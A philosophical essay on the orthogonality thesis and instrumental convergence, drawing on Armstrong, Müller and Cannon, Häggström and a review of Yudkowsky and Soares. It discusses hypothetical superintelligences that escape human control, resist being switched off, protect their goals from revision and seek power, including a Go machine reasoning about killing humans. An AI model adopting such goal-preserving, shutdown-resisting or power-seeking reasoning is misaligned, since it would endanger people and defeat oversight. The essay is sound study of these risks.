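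The thesis has exceptions even as a claim about what is possible. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says that the thesis, taken literally, is false. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that isn't hopelessly complicated and doesn't refer to their own intelligence.

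People care about the thesis because it is a premise in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

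The second premise is meant to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to escape our control would also be wise enough to treat us well. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the orthogonality thesis means that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

That still doesn't show that the machine would do any harm. To argue that it would, people usually add what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, that some things are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer both need electricity, and neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

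### Definition or discovery?

We can test the charge by replacing the word "intelligence" in the thesis with Bostrom's definition. The thesis then becomes the claim that almost any degree of skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends could be combined with almost any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is still informative if we define intelligence without mentioning goals. Suppose we define skill at poker as the ability to win money at it, without mentioning why anyone plays. The claim that any level of poker skill can go with any motive for playing could easily be false, perhaps because only people who love money ever practise enough to become great players. The definition doesn't rule this out, so we would have to study poker players to find out whether the claim is true.

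The definition does protect the thesis from counterexamples that rely on a goal being unreasonable, since an agent can be very good at reaching an absurd goal. Some philosophers prefer "thick" definitions, under which an agent counts as intelligent only if its ends are reasonable too. The thesis would then be false by definition, and we would have learned just as little about machines. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others explained AI safety ideas, points out that a definition can't change what a machine is able to do. If a machine can enclose a star to capture its energy, people have the same reason to worry about it whether or not they call it intelligent.

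The choice of words affects how plausible the thesis sounds. Armstrong notes that "all rational beings we design would follow the same morality" seems quite plausible, while "all super-efficient algorithms we design would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The joke shows only that our intuitions depend on the wording. A chess computer can't think about hunger, but the people who expect a superintelligence to become moral are imagining a system that can think about it.

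A commenter on Arbital's article made a more careful version of the charge. The commenter thinks the thesis is probably false if it covers every goal that we can't currently rule out, because we may yet discover that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. If it covers only the goals that powerful agents can have, it is a tautology. The danger is that people defend the second version and then use the first. They can avoid this by saying in advance what would prove the thesis wrong.

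### What would count against it

The Arbital article describes the orthogonality thesis as "meant to be empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", and distinguishes a weak form from a strong one.

If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would build factories, do research in metallurgy, and keep ourselves fed. The weak form of the thesis is that, since this problem is solvable, some possible agent solves it just because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent wouldn't need to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and could be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be if we were doing it for the money.

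The strong form is not true by definition, because discoveries about machines could show it to be false. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake might have to avoid thinking about how pointless they are, and this blind spot might make it worse at science. Someone who makes paperclips for money can think about their pointlessness freely, because she wants the money for other reasons. The agent might also find it unusually hard to keep its goal as it improved itself, or to build successors that shared the goal. Arbital accepts that either discovery would contradict the thesis.

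Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought such a failure was a serious possibility. In the discussion below Arbital's article, he suggested that a powerful system might contain many internal processes, some of them good mainly at spreading themselves. Keeping them working toward one goal could take constant effort, and a system with simple goals might need less. He also suggested that some useful algorithms might be able to pursue only goals about their own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

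Yudkowsky had given the orthogonality thesis a 99 percent probability. Christiano called that "clearly crazy" if the thesis means that agents with any goal can be fully as efficient as all others. Yudkowsky was thinking of a paperclip maximiser perhaps 95 percent as efficient as its rivals. Christiano estimated that if two projects are racing, and the productivity of each varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, a project with a 5 percent handicap would still win about 48 percent of the time. So the strong form of the thesis, which claims equal efficiency, could be slightly false without making much practical difference.

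Christiano also pointed out that most ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news. Human values are complicated, so they are more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a powerful machine can't keep. Evidence that intelligence restricts goals would not show that it restricts them to good ones, though critics often assume it would.

The arguments for the thesis vary a lot in strength. One is that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. A reader of Arbital compared this to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. The same argument would also "prove" that some brilliant minds think 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital reasonably answers the second comparison by pointing out that an engineer can love paperclips and still get all her sums right, but if she gets them wrong, her bridges will fall down.

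A better argument is that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, works for whatever goal we give it. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show what can exist in our world. Armstrong tries to fill this gap by arguing that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is some goal that no efficient real machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. That seems hard to believe about the goal of making paperclips. This argument supports the weak form of the thesis well, but it doesn't show that a machine with that goal would be as easy to build as one with a different goal.

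*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". For example, a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts and pays little attention to the stars. The paper concludes that scenarios in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic.

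This is a convincing account of how animals came to be intelligent, and it gives a reason to doubt that goals and abilities would be unrelated in machines that learn in a similar way. It is weaker evidence about which combinations of goals and abilities are possible, because an ability can serve goals other than the one it evolved for. For example, people inherited their curiosity from ancestors who needed it to find food, and some of them now use it to collect stamps.

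### Did the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument for existential risk, but think each is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The argument that children who practise IQ tests will make better doctors has the same flaw.

The first premise is about superintelligence, which Bostrom's 2014 book tentatively defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is human-like general intelligence to a greater degree. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without assessing the goal itself. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

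Müller and Cannon argue that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the second premise would then be true only of that part, while the first premise requires general intelligence as a whole. They therefore try using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout.

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, decide that it wasn't, and stop. A superintelligence might not do the same, because it might be unable to reflect on its goals, not be inclined to, never revise them, or revise them without acting on the revision. Müller and Cannon argue that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who applies the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence needs substantial new arguments.

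This step fails. People sometimes give up a goal after reflection, which shows that general intelligence allows such changes, but not that it makes them likely or that they lead everyone to the same goals. Generally intelligent people have very different goals. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and some of the serial killers have presumably thought about what they were doing without changing their goals.

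Now suppose that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon point out that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already have superhuman instrumental intelligence of a kind, and nobody thinks they will destroy humanity. AlphaGo has no information about the world outside the board. To become a threat, a Go program would have to reason about that world and recognise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But if it could do that, there is no obvious reason it would stop before asking whether winning at Go was worthwhile.

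They illustrate this by listing thoughts that an imaginary super-AlphaGo seems able or unable to have under the argument for existential risk. The machine can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". It apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find the distinction arbitrary.

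But AlphaGo is harmless because its skill covers only one game. Legg and Hutter's definition is also instrumental, but it requires success in a wide range of environments. So a machine could have very broad instrumental intelligence, and be dangerous, without judging its final goal.

Müller and Cannon's own example helps to show that the line isn't arbitrary. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters most. The general might decide to lose a battle to win the war. Her view is much wider than the soldier's, but she still judges everything by whether it helps to win the war. Whether her side deserves to win is a different kind of question, and many excellent generals have never asked it.

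Müller and Cannon have a point about the word "intelligence". Anyone who makes the argument should say which sense they mean, and should use the same sense to show that superintelligence is coming and that it might be heartless. Müller and Cannon also think that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they encourage more work on the question in case they are wrong.

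### What a paperclip maximiser would think about its goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He goes through the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon listed for a superintelligence with a strange goal.

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
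| It can't reflect on its final goal | No, because a superintelligence can think about anything that people can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | It probably does sometimes, but nobody knows how often |
| It reflects but never revises the goal | Right, apart from rare special cases |
| It revises the goal but doesn't act on the new one | No, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

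Most of the argument depends on the third answer. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It needs some way to compare the two goals, and since it hasn't switched yet, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more, so it keeps it.

There are exceptions in which an agent would change its goal, but it would use the old goal to decide whether to adopt the new one. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code and demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it stops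 caring about paperclips. In Bostrom's less dramatic cases, an agent might make itself value keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever machine built to maximise paperclips couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. This seems to rule out counterexamples by definition, because no behaviour could count as a paperclip maximiser changing its mind on reflection. Häggström later admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

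Other critics have attacked the mechanism itself. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent who abandons a goal isn't being instrumentally irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose all interest in the wall overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. On the first day she has the goal and works toward it, but she doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. On their view, she isn't instrumentally irrational on either day.

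In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic gave the natural answer, which is the moment Marian decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall, and she chose something she knew would prevent it. This seems right about Marian as most of us would imagine her, because wanting a blue wall usually means caring now about how the wall will look on Friday.

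Another commenter showed that the two sides are describing different agents. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world on day *t*, let $V_0$ be the goal that the agent has today, and let $V_t$ be the goal it will have on day *t*. An agent could choose the plan with the highest value of either of these sums:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

The first agent judges the whole future by its present goal, while the second judges each day by the goal it will have that day. Suppose both make 10 paperclips a day, and each can rewrite itself tonight to want something trivially easy, which would earn it 100 points a day.

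| Total over two days | Keep the goal | Switch tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by today's goal | **10 + 10 = 20** | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Judged by each day's own goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | **10 + 100 = 110** |

The first agent protects its goal and the second gives it up, though they are equally good at calculating. So Häggström's mechanism works for agents of the first kind, but intelligence alone doesn't imply that a machine will be one of them. The paper allows for other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. The commenter's forecast about engineering, which may be right, is that we are likely to build machines of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that aren't.

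Häggström says that the Go machine can consider any thought on the list of forbidden thoughts. It might not believe them, but intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, then the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false for this machine when the number of wins stays the same.

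This answer depends partly on reading "utility" in a way that suits the machine. His simpler answer is that the machine could agree that killing people violates the Ten Commandments or causes suffering, and still not care. Similarly, a historian can know what would have pleased Genghis Khan without wanting it to happen.

### What if there are moral facts?

The machine might find it harder to stay indifferent if some things are objectively wrong. The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, calls this the "motivating belief objection". Some true beliefs may motivate anyone who holds them. If moral beliefs are like that, and a more intelligent being has more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent being will act morally.

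Häggström concedes that this could defeat most of his reasoning, but he thinks that three things would all have to be true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that discovers them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each part. The third looks especially doubtful to anyone who has known they ought to do something and not done it, though some philosophers would say such a person doesn't fully understand the duty.

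Bostrom has a reply that doesn't require him to deny any moral facts. Even if everyone who fully understood the moral truth would act on it, an agent could be perfect at instrumental reasoning and lack whatever faculty it takes to understand morality fully. This reply depends on his definition of intelligence, and would fail if the definition included that faculty. But the practical question would still be whether someone could build a powerful machine without that faculty.

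Müller and Cannon consider whether moral relativism could rescue the argument. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't improve a machine's goals. But then, they say, someone who warns about human extinction can only mean that it is bad in their own ethics, and can't discuss it with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about moral realism and still argues about ethics almost daily. The argument about risk also doesn't need moral relativism, because people can agree that a tiger is dangerous without first settling whether it is making a moral mistake.

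We can take the risk seriously without deciding whether the Tall Order is true. Suppose someone gives it a 30 percent chance of being true and thinks that its truth would remove all danger. If it is false, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Her overall estimate is then 0.7 × 10 percent, or 7 percent, which is still hardly reassuring. These numbers are invented, but Häggström makes the same point in general terms.

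Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not be good for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe.

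Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there might be several places where it could settle, some much better for people than others. Engineers would then need to find out which starting points lead to the good ones.

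### Does "steering" assume the conclusion?

Chilson (2026) similarly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The accusation appears in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason. Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission.

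Chilson argues that if intelligence is defined as predicting and steering the world, "any sufficiently intelligent system is, by definition, a world-shaping agent", so the danger follows from the definition. He objects that prediction and steering are different capacities. Google Maps can predict how long a journey will take, but it can't drive the car or clear the traffic.

Chilson is right that the two capacities are different, but the charge rests on confusing having an ability with being disposed to use it. Under this definition, a highly intelligent machine *can* steer events well, but we can't infer from the definition whether it will do so unasked, or what it will steer toward. A locksmith may be able to open every door in the street and never open one uninvited, so her skill alone isn't enough to predict a burglary.

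A machine needs a goal to be good at steering, but the goal needn't last. A machine that adopted whatever goal a user typed in, worked on it for ten minutes and then dropped it could be very good at steering. Chilson, however, includes "persistent goals" among the things that steering requires. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI to have lasting goals of its own, but they have to argue for this separately.

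Chilson's charge that the definition has catastrophe built into it conflicts with another of his arguments. He says markets meet the definition because they both predict and steer, since prices reflect expected shortages and direct resources to where people value them most. He adds that markets have produced prosperity, not catastrophe. If he is right, something can meet the definition and be harmless, so the definition doesn't have catastrophe built into it.

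Chilson is more convincing about the link between prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can build a superhuman predictor that doesn't steer, because good predictions take planning and experiments. Chilson answers that a weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but still wouldn't control the weather. He is right, and his example shows that a system that steers to improve its predictions may not steer anything else. It is still unclear whether a system that gets very good at planning experiments can also plan other things. People who are good at one kind of planning are often good at others, but a machine might be more specialised.

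### Do language models only predict?

Chilson also makes the factual claim that today's language models "do not optimize toward goals", cannot act in the world, and are "prediction without steering". Companies do build agents from them, but he says the parts that set goals, plan and carry out the plans are "crafted, not grown", with traditional techniques that engineers can interpret.

The agents of 2026 are strong evidence against both halves of this claim. GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary software, and it worked out how to win ARC Prize's games without instructions. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "steering".

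The planning also seems to have come from the trained model, because the software that ARC Prize put around Astra only managed what Astra carried over between requests. An engineer could understand all of that software without knowing why Astra chose a particular move.

Developers first train these models to predict text, but a training method doesn't limit what a system can do afterwards. Someone who learned to cook by guessing the next line of thousands of recipes would still be cooking when she made dinner.

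Part of Chilson's scepticism is still justified. Astra steered within tasks that people had set, and its success at games doesn't show that it has goals when it has no task. Finding out whether such models have lasting goals, and what those goals are, requires studying how they behave across many situations, especially when they have a chance to do something nobody asked for.

### What is left when we drop the word

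In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "words are just words" and ask only that readers use their definition of intelligence when judging their claims. Almost all of their worries can be stated without the word "intelligence", and most of them could be false, which means those worries aren't true merely by definition.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that a machine could be extremely good at getting results in the real world and have almost any goal, with little or no loss of ability. Researchers could begin to test this by training copies of the same model in a sealed environment to pursue different goals, some harmless and some not, and checking whether any of the copies got worse at unrelated work. If the copies with cruel or pointless goals consistently did worse at that work, that would be evidence against the strong form.

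Another claim is that ordinary training won't reliably give machines the goals we want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more data and computing power tend to correct a machine's mistaken predictions, but that nothing similar corrects its goals when they are wrong. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can both become more skilled without coming any closer to agreeing about who should win. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, but it doesn't establish how often it will happen. Developers work hard to make their machines behave well, so the result depends on how good their methods are.

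*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds that nobody yet has a satisfactory general way to formally state the claim that machines with very different goals would all seek power, let alone a formal argument for it. The claim is intuitively appealing because power is useful for so many things. But even a machine with a bad goal might not seek power if it cared only about the next few minutes, or if seeking power was likely to get it switched off.

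Finally, a machine that sought power would have to be able to get it. Chilson argues, without relying on any definition of intelligence, that economies, societies and ecosystems are too complicated for even a superintelligence to predict accurately, and that they would resist whatever it tried to do. This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could plan the future of civilisation in detail. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could achieve smaller goals, such as robbing a bank, which don't require forecasting the economy.
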